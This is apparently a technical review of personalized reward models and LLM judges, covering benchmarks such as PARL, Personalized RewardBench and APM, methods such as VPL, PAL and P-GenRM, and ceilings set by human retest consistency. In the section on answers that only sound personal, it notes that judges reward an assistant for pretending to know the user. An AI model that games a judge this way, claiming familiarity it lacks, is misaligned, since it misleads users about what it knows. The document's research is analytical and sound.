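Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how sensitive it is to small differences. A factor is close to 1 when the person's text scores well above the imitation, and exactly ½ when they tie. A rubric that gives the person's text the same score as each of three imitations receives a reward of ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. The reward is high only if the rubric scores the person's text above every imitation.

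PARL-B uses Γ as its main reward. PARL-A multiplies Γ by S(y), so the person's text must also score well on the rubric itself. PARL-0 leaves out Γ and rewards only a high score for the person's text.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. Seven methods, all using Qwen3-8B, generated the competing texts, and the much larger Qwen3-235B judged them. A text passed only if it met every criterion in the person's rubric. The table shows the pass rate of people's own texts minus the pass rate of the best competing method.

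| Who wrote the rubrics | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | +0.001 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained for the task | +0.007 | +0.004 | −0.022 |
| PARL-0 | 0.000 | −0.031 | −0.001 |
| PARL-A | +0.026 | +0.078 | +0.018 |
| PARL-B | +0.003 | +0.036 | +0.054 |

The untrained models' rubrics can't distinguish people's own writing from imitations. PARL-0's rubrics are useless for a different reason, because they are so lenient that nearly every text passes. On Amazon reviews, all the people's own texts passed, and so did almost all the competing texts.

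PARL-A and PARL-B ranked people's own texts first on all three tasks, but by margins of only 0.003 to 0.078. On Reddit, 84.8% of people's own posts passed PARL-A's rubrics, compared with 77.0% of posts from the best imitator and 21.9% of posts written without the person's history. So the rubrics separate people's own posts from generic ones much better than from good imitations. They still did better than a plain judge that read the same history and gave a score from 1 to 5. On Reddit that judge scored people's own posts below some generic ones, and on headlines its scores followed no clear pattern.

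On Amazon reviews, removing the consistency check cut PARL-A's margin from 0.026 to 0.011, and removing reinforcement learning cut it to 0.001. Without reinforcement learning, the model also produced a usable rubric for only 49.1% of users, compared with 99.3% for the full method. A rubric writer trained on one set of Amazon reviews also worked on reviews of CDs and vinyl by people who were not in its training data.

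The Reddit result has another possible explanation. The strongest imitators were models fine-tuned on people's real texts, and they may have learned to write like an ordinary Reddit user. A rubric could then earn its reward by detecting general signs of human writing, such as slang, typos or uneven structure, without capturing much about the particular user. Scoring one person's posts with another person's rubric would test this. If those posts passed nearly as often as the posts of the user the rubric was built for, the rubric would mostly be detecting human writing in general.

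Like LaMP, PARL treats the text a person wrote as the text they would prefer. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that drafts reviews in a person's voice, but much less so for an assistant that answers their questions.

### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built *Personalized RewardBench* from LaMP-QA to test reward models and judges directly. It has 2,830 pairs of answers, one pair for each user: 767 about arts and entertainment, 989 about lifestyle and 1,074 about society and culture.

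Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in every pair, each in at most 100 words. For both, it received the question, ten relevant items from the user's history and the criteria from LaMP-QA. Its instructions were to use this material in the first answer and to avoid the criteria in the second. In the PhD case, the first answer recommends an open talk with the supervisor and a change of method. The second mentions the student's interests in detail but discusses only the research itself. The benchmark counts the first answer as the one the user prefers.

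Five annotators who could see the criteria scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a final checker sent faulty answers back for rewriting. On the personal criteria, the first answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 and the second answers 1.44 to 1.49, depending on the subject. The second answers also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject, which doesn't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two answers differ only in how well they fit the user. These gaps are much smaller than the one on personal criteria, but they are large enough to help a judge pick the first answer without considering the user.

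The best judge in the study was right 75.94% of the time on one subject and about 74.8% of the time over all 2,830 pairs. Ma and colleagues present the 75.94% score as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization, but the judges saw only the question and the two answers, not the user's profile.

| Judge, without the user's profile | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
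| InternLM2 7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Classifier that sees only function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| *Gemini-3-Flash given the profile and the true criteria* | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash wrote the answers and was also the best judge of them in all three subjects. A preference for its own writing can't explain this, since it wrote both answers. However, it may use the same criteria for a good answer when judging as when writing, and so would judge an answer written to avoid certain points as incomplete.

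### Why judges beat chance without knowing the user

If the answers in each pair differed only in how well they suited the user, a judge with no information about the user would be right half the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to an overlap between what the user wants and what most people consider good advice. For example, a student who asks whether to tell a supervisor something will probably get better advice from an answer that discusses talking to the supervisor, and a judge can recognize this without the student's history.

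The researchers also tested whether style alone could identify the right answers. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but," told satisfying answers from violating ones 61 to 65% of the time. Another, given only features such as length and punctuation, did about as well. Ma and colleagues take these scores as evidence that style can't explain the results, although 65% is well above chance and close to GPT-5.1's score on two of the three subjects. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers, so the judges may not use the same cues. Rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that those models relied more on content than on phrasing.

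The right measure of personalization on this benchmark is therefore how far a judge's score rises from about 75% toward 98% when the judge is given information about the user.

### Adding the user's history

When Ma and colleagues put the user's past posts in the prompt, accuracy was lower than with no user information. Reward models train on pairs of prompts and answers, so they have not learned to use a list of old questions on other topics. Those questions also don't directly answer the current one. For example, a user's questions about funding and software don't show how they feel about their supervisor.

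Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model, called a planner, on LaMP-QA's training questions to predict a user's criteria from the new question and the user's history. The judge receives these predicted criteria instead of the raw history. This brought accuracy back to the user-blind level and often above it, though still far below the 98% that Gemini-3-Flash reached with the true criteria. The judge no longer has to infer the criteria from the history, so the main weakness is now errors in the planner's predictions.

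Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of reward model, including one based on SynthesizeMe, with and without a user profile. The profile improved 12 of 15 results with Llama 3.1 8B as the base, but only 5 of 15 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, although several of the smaller models were more accurate to begin with.

### Do benchmark scores predict better assistants?

Ma and colleagues tested whether six reward models could improve the answers of a very small assistant, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first test, the assistant wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the second, they used PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train the assistant to score higher on the reward model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then graded the results against the user's criteria. On the benchmark's own answer pairs, the grader's choice matched the human annotators' choice 97.5% of the time.

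In the table, rank 1 is best and the accuracy is the mean of the three subjects.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Rank when picking from 16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

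Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For picking from 16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26. After PPO it is 0.37. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how reward models perform in use, and its correlations are higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, which were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, ρ would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. InternLM2 1.8B, the least accurate model on the benchmark, came second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90, so the data are too limited to show whether the benchmark is useful or nearly useless.

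PPO also had large effects that the correlations don't show. The untrained assistant's average grade was about 0.14. Training with InternLM2 7B raised it to 0.33, while training with Skywork 3B or InternLM2 20B lowered it to below 0.10. Skywork 3B and InternLM2 7B are only four points apart on this benchmark.

### Answers that only sound personal

The *APM* experiment in which the better writer got higher personalization scores exposed a second weakness in judges. Spohn and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B answer the same prompts under several instructions, none of which contained information about the user. One instruction was to write as if it knew the user well, and another was to be warm. The judge scored the answers once for quality and three times for personalization: with no information about the user, with a random list of traits, and with a written persona.

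| Instruction to the assistant | Quality | Personal (no user information) | Personal (trait list) | Personal (persona) | Sign-balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |

Pretending to know the user raised the first personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the judge rated the answers as worse. Giving the judge a trait list or a persona made the effect much smaller in points but did not remove it. Some averages in the persona column are below 1, so the column can't really be using the stated scale of 1 to 10, and its scores can only be compared with each other. Training an assistant on such scores would teach it to say "given what you've told me" to people who had told it nothing.

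The last column shows the remedy. The judge scores each answer on ten narrow features of style, such as how persuasive, casual or gentle it is. For each feature, a coin flip decides whether the score s stays as it is or becomes 11 − s. The average over many coin flips is

½ × s + ½ × (11 − s) = 5.5,

whatever s was. A judge that loves persuasive answers gains nothing for them, because half the time the rule rewards the opposite. All the assistants that ignored the user scored within about 2% of 5.5, as the rule predicts.

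The full benchmark applies the same idea to simulated users. Each user has traits that show in how they write their prompts, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. A random table C, hidden from the assistant, turns traits into preferences. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers, and in another they may want answers that are not casual. If aᵤ is the list of the user's traits, the user's preferences are p = C aᵤ, and the reward for an answer y is

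r = p₁ J₁(y) + p₂ J₂(y) + … + p₁₀ J₁₀(y),

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's score for feature j. Each entry of C is as likely to be positive as negative, and its sign has nothing to do with the answer. For an assistant that ignores the user's history, every term therefore averages zero, however biased the judge is. Stereotypes don't help either, since the link between trait and preference is arbitrary.

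An assistant can do better only by learning the links from feedback. Spohn and colleagues let each method learn from 4,000 simulated users and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured the ratio of users who got a better answer than the unpersonalized assistant gave to users who got a worse one. With Qwen3.5-27B, the best approach used a small classifier to guess the user's strongest preference and told the assistant to follow it, which gave a ratio of 1.79. Telling the assistant the true preference gave 2.88, and retrieving examples from similar users gave only 1.17. The classifier's ratio rose from 1.52 with one earlier prompt per user to 2.21 with four.

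The drawback of this design is that it involves no real people. People's preferences are not random, and some links between how they write and what they like to read may be genuine and useful, but APM deliberately gives no credit for knowing them.

### Labels people gave and labels others inferred

Each case in these tests needs a label, a record of which answer or text is right. These labels come from very different sources.

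| Test | What counts as right | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The answer with the higher rating | The person, who read both answers |
| LaMP, tasks 1 to 3 | The person's citation, tag or star rating | The person, but about a paper, film or product |
| LaMP, tasks 4 to 7, and ExPerT | Closeness to what the person wrote | Inferred from the person's writing |
| LaMP-QA | Meeting the needs in the asker's account | Inferred from the person's stated needs |
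| PARL | Ranking the person's text above imitations | Inferred from the person's writing |
| Personalized RewardBench | The answer written to meet the criteria | Inferred from the person's stated needs |
| APM | Fit with randomly assigned preferences | No person involved |

Only the first row records a first-person judgment of a chatbot's answer. Inferred labels, however, are cheap and consistent, and they let a researcher build pairs in which one answer is right for a known reason, which PRISM's ratings never provide. They also let a tester find specific faults, such as a judge ignoring the criteria it was given.

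Their weakness is that a mistake in the inference becomes part of the answer key. If the bored PhD student had already spoken to the supervisor twice but left that out of the post, the student might well prefer the answer about the research itself. The benchmark would still mark a judge wrong for choosing that answer. The 98% that Gemini-3-Flash reached with the true criteria measures how reliably it applies them. Measuring how often those criteria lead to the answer the asker prefers would require showing askers both answers and letting them choose.

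## Training one judge on many users

Most of the judges described so far learn about a person from the prompt. A judge can also learn how tastes differ by training on many people's choices. It then needs only a few choices from a new user to place that user among the tastes it has already seen. A strong baseline for this approach is the reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on everyone's choices with no personal information, which did better than all their prompted judges.

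### From a shared score to a score for each user

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is −log of its probability.

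Suppose Ann prefers a short answer A and Ben prefers a long answer B to the same question. If one score r is shared by both users and d = r(A) − r(B), the total loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d). It is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 1.39, so the best shared score gives each answer a 50% probability for both users. If three users in four share Ann's taste, the best d is about 1.1. The model then gives A a 75% probability for every user, so it always predicts the wrong answer for Ben.

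Now let the score depend on the user, r(answer, u). Let f be −1 for the short answer, A, and +1 for the long one, B. Let u be −2 for Ann and +2 for Ben, and let r = u × f. For Ann, A scores 2 and B scores −2, so the probability that she prefers A is σ(4), or 98%. Ben's scores are reversed, so he prefers B with the same probability. The total loss falls to 0.04.

The user's number u has to affect the two answers' scores differently. If the model only added the same bonus b(u) to every answer, the bonus would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In real systems, u is a list of hundreds of numbers called a user vector, and nobody decides in advance that one of them stands for length. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain this vector.

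### VPL: inferring a hidden vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that infers a user's vector from two to eight of their choices. Besides ordinary preference data, VPL requires only a record of which choices came from the same person.

A language model first converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. A small network, the encoder, reads these lists for the user's past choices and estimates a hidden vector z. Its estimate is a range, with a mean and a spread, because a few choices leave room for doubt. The program draws a z from this range, and a second network uses it to score each new answer. Both networks train together to maximize

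average log P(the user's actual choice, given z) − β × KL.

KL measures how far the estimated range for z is from the standard range that the model would assume for a stranger. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from moving or narrowing the range more than the user's choices justify. But in the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to 0 on the other. This almost removed the penalty on the first and removed it entirely on the second, so the spread may be a poor guide to how uncertain the model should be.

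VPL was tested on simulated users. In the first dataset, two users both rank birds first and rabbits last, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. On the dog-and-cat pairs, VPL was right 100% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer the same score for every user. In the second dataset, one user always picks the more helpful answer and the other always picks the more honest one. VPL was right 74.8% of the time and the pooled model 49.8%.

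The gap in the second test is partly due to its design. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so no score shared by both users could do better than chance. The test shows that VPL can distinguish two kinds of user, but it doesn't measure how often real people differ like this. When all the choices came from one kind of user, VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create artificial users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed.

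### PAL: mixing shared prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each answer is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point a, and the user tends to prefer whichever answer is closer to it:

P(A preferred to B) = h(distance²(B, a) − distance²(A, a)),

where h turns the difference into a probability, as σ does. PAL builds each user's ideal point from K prototypes that all users share:

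a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K,

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Imagine a line from 0 (very brief) to 10 (very detailed), with one prototype at each end. A user with weight 0.8 on "brief" and 0.2 on "detailed" has an ideal point of 2. An answer at 3 is closer to it than an answer at 7, so the user probably prefers the first. Ryan and colleagues, who re-implemented PAL as a baseline for SynthesizeMe, describe the prototypes as archetypal personas, but PAL learns them from data and they need not match any type of person we would recognize.

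Training jointly fits the prototypes, every user's weights, and a network that places answers in the space. For a new user, PAL learns only the K weights. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the question.

Using more prototypes hardly helped predict real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. One prototype for everybody scored 59.3%, five scored 59.7% and ten scored 59.5%. PAL scored 95.2%, against 75.4% for a shared model, on pairs of images to which the researchers had added color filters to create groups with opposite tastes.

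Chen and colleagues attribute the first result to the data. The people who collected the summary choices gave annotators strict rules and kept only those who agreed with them often enough, which removed much of the disagreement a personalized model could learn. In an image dataset that also used a rubric, people who labeled the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the revised conference version, used a variant of the summary data in which most users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. PAL scored 92.8% on users it had trained on and 91.6% on new users after seeing ten choices from each. A rival personalized method scored about 55% on new users. PAL's scores are high, but they are weak evidence of how fast it would learn a real person's taste, because a rule assigned the preferences.

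### EpiPersona: separating traits from the moment

Someone may like brief answers while driving and long ones on a quiet evening. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier methods mix such passing needs with lasting traits, and so do badly when a new conversation is unlike the old ones. Their method, EpiPersona, tries to separate the two.

For each of a user's past choices, EpiPersona gives a language model the conversation, the chosen and rejected answers, and a prompt asking which lasting preference explains the choice. It takes the model's internal activations instead of a written reply and replaces them with the nearest entry in a codebook, a shared list of learned vectors (256 for PRISM). The set of these entries, or codewords, represents the user. Two people who chose brevity in unrelated conversations can share a codeword, so what the judge learns from one applies to the other.

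EpiPersona then combines the codewords with the current conversation, in one of two ways:

- **Version A** writes a short description of what this user wants in this conversation and gives it to an ordinary prompted judge. It trains on descriptions that a larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote from users' real choices.
- **Version B** scores the answers itself and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Both versions also have a training term that stops the model from relying on a handful of codewords.

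None of the test users or their conversations appeared in the training data. On PRISM, version A beat a judge with no information about the user by about three points, reaching 59.4% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 59.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. On Chatbot Arena, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points respectively, well inside the margin of error. Asking a language model to summarize the user's history, with no training, brought the Llama judge to as much as 58.4% on PRISM, so the trained codebook may add only about a point there.

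With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, Version B scored 60.2% on PRISM and the pooled Bradley-Terry model scored 56.6%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 58.5% and 57.1%. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so Version B's advantage is fairly convincing for the smaller model but not for the larger one, where VPL was also only 0.3 points behind.

### P-GenRM: reasoning about the user before scoring

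The trained models above output a number or a brief description. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write an analysis before choosing an answer. The model receives the new question, the two answers, three of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. It describes the user, derives weighted criteria for this question, scores both answers against them and picks the answer with the higher score.

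The training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 writes analyses for users in the training data, working from both their choices and their stated criteria. The researchers filter these analyses before the model learns to write similar ones.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model now has to work from past choices alone. It earns 1 point if it gives the answer the user chose the higher score. It also earns up to 0.5 points if another language model finds that its analysis covers what the user said they wanted.
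3. **Harder cases.** The share of difficult pairs rises, and only the right verdict earns a reward.

In the second stage, an analysis that covers 60% of the user's wishes therefore earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 points if the judge picks the right answer and 0.3 points if it picks the wrong one.

The weights can change with the topic. In a published example, one PRISM user asks for music recommendations and later asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions. Creativity has a weight of 10 for the music question but isn't listed for the ethics question, where openness to philosophical discussion has a weight of 15. The same example shows why written reasoning needs checking. In the analysis, the user's concern for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but values and tone then get a weight of only 5.

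On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, P-GenRM built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3%. Without P-GenRM's training, the same Llama model scored 52.0% with no information about the user and 56.2% with the user's past choices in the prompt. The imitation stage of training alone raised the score to 57.1%, so nearly all of P-GenRM's gain over the 56.2% baseline came from the later stages.

P-GenRM can write several analyses and average their scores. Using 16 analyses based on the user's own history and eight based on the histories of similar users raised its accuracy to 68.1%. Using 32 analyses based only on the user's own history reached 67.7%, so adding similar users' histories mainly saved computing time.

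### The margin over pooled data

Both 2026 studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM data that Ryan and colleagues had filtered, but their pooled models scored very differently.

| Judge built on Llama 3.1 8B | EpiPersona study | P-GenRM study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, nothing about the user | no figure | 52.0% |
| Prompted, with past choices | no figure | 56.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 57.1% | 63.3% |
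| VPL | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| PAL | no figure | 56.7% |
| EpiPersona, version B | 58.5% | no figure |
| P-GenRM | no figure | 65.3% |

VPL scored almost the same in both studies, but the pooled model scored six points higher in the P-GenRM study, probably because it had more training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered choices, whereas the training split in the EpiPersona study has only 2,177 current pairs from PRISM, plus users' histories. VPL beat the pooled model trained on little data and clearly lost to the one trained on a lot. If VPL and PAL were trained only on the filtered pairs in the P-GenRM study, part of their deficit there is due to having less data rather than to their methods.

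On PRISM, P-GenRM scores 2.0 points higher than the better pooled model, which already scores 11 points higher than the prompted judge with no user information. On Arena, P-GenRM's advantage over the pooled model is 5.5 points, but each figure has a standard error of about two points. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe again did no better than the pooled model on PRISM.

Even the 2.0 points may not all come from the user's history, because P-GenRM, unlike the pooled model, also reasons before it scores. Training P-GenRM the same way without any history would separate the two effects. The pooled model may also infer some personal taste from the questions people ask.

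### Users with little or no history

A judge with no data on a new user can treat them as the average user. PAL does this by averaging the prototype weights of everyone it was trained on. On real choices between summaries, it was almost as accurate for new users (59.5%) as for users it had trained on (59.7%), because it had learned so little about individuals.

The more complicated people's tastes are, the more choices the judge needs from a new user. On the summary-length data, PAL did as well on new users as on familiar ones after about 20 choices. It used two prototypes there, with weights that add up to 1, so it had only one number to learn for each new user. With more prototypes, the model can describe more kinds of people but needs more choices from each one. In 2024 simulations by Chen and colleagues, personalizing with too few choices per user worked worse than not personalizing.

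P-GenRM shows a similar risk. On Arena it scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two choices it scored below the pooled model's 67.2%, so a developer would do better to use the pooled score until a user has made at least three choices. The eight-point jump from two to three choices is surprisingly large, and the exact threshold is uncertain because the standard errors are about two points.

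Data from similar users is a poor substitute for the person's own record. When P-GenRM used only the eight analyses based on similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%, well below the pooled model's.

Another solution is to choose the questions carefully. In the pet example, asking about dogs and cats identifies the user at once, whereas everyone gives the same answer about birds and rabbits. VPL can search for the set of questions whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest using it with language models too, but a chatbot would have to interrupt its users to ask the questions.

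Newcomers may also answer carelessly. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the simulated users' past choices, VPL still beat the pooled model, and it was more robust when given more past choices. When they reversed half, the choices carried no information and VPL did only as well as the pooled model.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested P-GenRM outside its training data, on LaMP-QA, with three items from each user's history. Reward models had to rank six assistants by how well they answered. P-GenRM's rank correlation with the reference ranking, averaged over three subjects, was 0.638, against 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. That gap is no bigger than the effect of the smallest possible change in one subject's ranking. The reference ranking came from other language models, not from the people who asked the questions.

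### Would longer histories or better models widen the margin?

The small margins for individual data may reflect short histories and early methods, and some of the evidence supports this. In the P-GenRM study's tests on PRISM, VPL and PAL scored five to seven points below the pooled model, while the newer P-GenRM scored above it. EpiPersona also beat its own pooled baseline. Where researchers built strong differences between users into the data, personalized models won by 20 points or more.

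Bigger models have not helped much, however. Moving from 8B models to Llama 3.1 70B increased P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model from 2.0 points to 2.8 on PRISM, but reduced it from 5.5 points to 2.3 on Arena. EpiPersona did worse on the larger of its two base models. On the real summary data, adding prototypes to PAL made no difference, which suggests that the limit was in the choices rather than the model.

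Whether longer histories help is mostly untested. P-GenRM stopped improving at three choices, but it was tested with no more than four. PRISM isn't suited to testing much longer histories, because its users in PersonalRewardBench have only about 23 pairs each, and several of those can come from a single question. A fair test would need people who made hundreds of choices without being given a rubric for what to prefer, and a pooled model trained on the same choices to compare against.

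## How closely a judge could match a person, and how closely it does

Even a judge that knew everything about a person would get some of their choices wrong, because people don't always repeat their own choices. Someone comparing the same two answers may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday. Agreement of 70% could be close to the best any judge can do if people change their choices that often, but it is a poor result if they rarely do. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing people's self-consistency, which is how often they give the same verdict when they judge the same thing again.

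### The ceiling on a two-way choice

Suppose a person has a settled preference on each pair of answers, but each verdict has a probability e, below one half, of departing from it because of a slip, a distraction or a passing mood. Suppose also that these departures are independent of each other.

The person judges the same pair twice. The two verdicts agree if both follow the settled preference, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both depart from it, which has probability e². Two departures always agree because there is only one other answer to pick. Retest agreement is therefore

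a = (1 − e)² + e².

The best possible judge knows the settled preference and always predicts it. It is right whenever the person follows that preference, so its agreement is 1 − e. A tester can't observe e directly, but can work it out from a, since

2a − 1 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)².

Taking the square root and rearranging gives

best possible agreement = 1 − e = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

| Retest agreement (a) | Chance of a departure (e) | Best possible judge |
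|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |

A judge could match a person's choices more often than the person repeats them when asked again, because a retest compares two noisy choices, while a perfect judge's prediction adds no noise of its own. A judge that only equals the retest agreement may therefore still have room to improve.

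The formula is a special case of an older rule. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test score and the true score behind it equals the square root of the test's reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule to set a ceiling for models that predict how authentic people find images. It lowers the ceiling further because the models' predictions vary between training runs. A prompted judge's predictions can also vary between runs. He and colleagues, for instance, drew the examples for each annotator and configuration only once, and they acknowledge that some variation from the choice of examples may remain unmeasured.

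### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that e is the same for every pair. Suppose people always make the same choice on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half. Retest agreement is then 75%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But a perfect judge would match people on all of the first half and only half of the second, which is 75% overall. When e varies between pairs, the true ceiling lies between the retest agreement and the formula's result, so a retest agreement of 80% means a ceiling between 80% and 89%.

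A person's preference may also change between the two sessions. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) studies choices between gambles using a theory in which a person's true preferences may change between blocks of questions but stay fixed within a block, where only random error varies. Birnbaum and Bahra had seen people reverse their choices on all twenty problems from one block to the next, which random error alone would be very unlikely to produce. A retest that mixes real change with noise makes people look more erratic than they are, and a judge with information about the change could exceed the ceiling. The *individual true and error model* (2020) separates real change from noise by using answers to the same or similar questions asked twice within each block, and it gives every choice its own error rate between 0 and 0.5.

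Memory can instead make the ceiling look higher than it is, because people who remember their first verdict may repeat it to seem consistent, which raises retest agreement.

The derivation also assumes that departures from a person's usual choice are unpredictable. If someone tends to pick the left-hand answer when tired, a judge that knew the layout and the time of day could predict some of those choices and exceed the ceiling. Because the extra accuracy would come from the person's habits, it would not improve an assistant trained on the judge's verdicts.

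### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with chatbot answers. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT history and recent events, then compared answers to questions they had actually asked. One model wrote both answers in each pair, one with nine entries from the participant's profile and one without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better," where the midpoint meant the answers were about the same.

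Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

| First verdict | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

Weak preferences seem to change more often than strong ones, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The rates may also understate how consistent people would be if they had to pick one answer, because switching to "about the same" did not count as repeating a preference. Even so, after three days people did not repeat about a quarter of the preferences they had called strong.

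The researchers then kept only the 291 pairs with a strong preference and tested how well judges predicted them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the question, the profile entries and both answers, was right 58.1% of the time. Always picking the answer written without the profile would have scored 55.0%. When GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders, it picked the answer that used the profile 67.2% of the time, while the participants picked it 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 seems to have favored answers for being personalized, whether or not the person liked them.

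Even the 55.0% baseline is a low one to compare the judge against. Participants mostly preferred the version without the profile when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and the version with it when Claude Opus 5 did. The study's figures for each model imply that always picking the more popular version for that model would score about 64%, without reading either answer.

The study's own model scored 72.8%, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But if the ceiling lies between 74% and 85%, the model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below it. The retest rate is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it is based on 46 repeated judgments.

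Much of what this model learned was also general taste. It rates each pair on features such as length and relevance, and it learned how to weight them from other participants' choices. The two largest weights favored more headings and greater length. The model scored 67.0% using only features of the answers' form and quality, and 72.8% with three added features about the use of personal information.

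### Ratings of the same thing

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train assistants don't reflect real preferences. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, which they counted as inconsistent.

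They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. That median and the one-in-five figure can both be true if a few people supplied many consistent pairs. But the study also gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all the pairs. With four-fifths of the pairs less than 15 points apart, the rest would need to average nearly 60 points, far more than the closer analysis suggests. The one-in-five figure is the safest of the three to rely on.

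A closer analysis covered 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by likely cause:

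- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one, as with the greeting.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** The person formed a view on the spot, and a different consideration came to mind each time. The answer about Kanye can seem balanced or evasive.
- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** The person seems to have misread the task, for instance by giving 47 to an answer that merely repeated the question.
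- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case).** The person cared about the matter and hadn't made up their mind.

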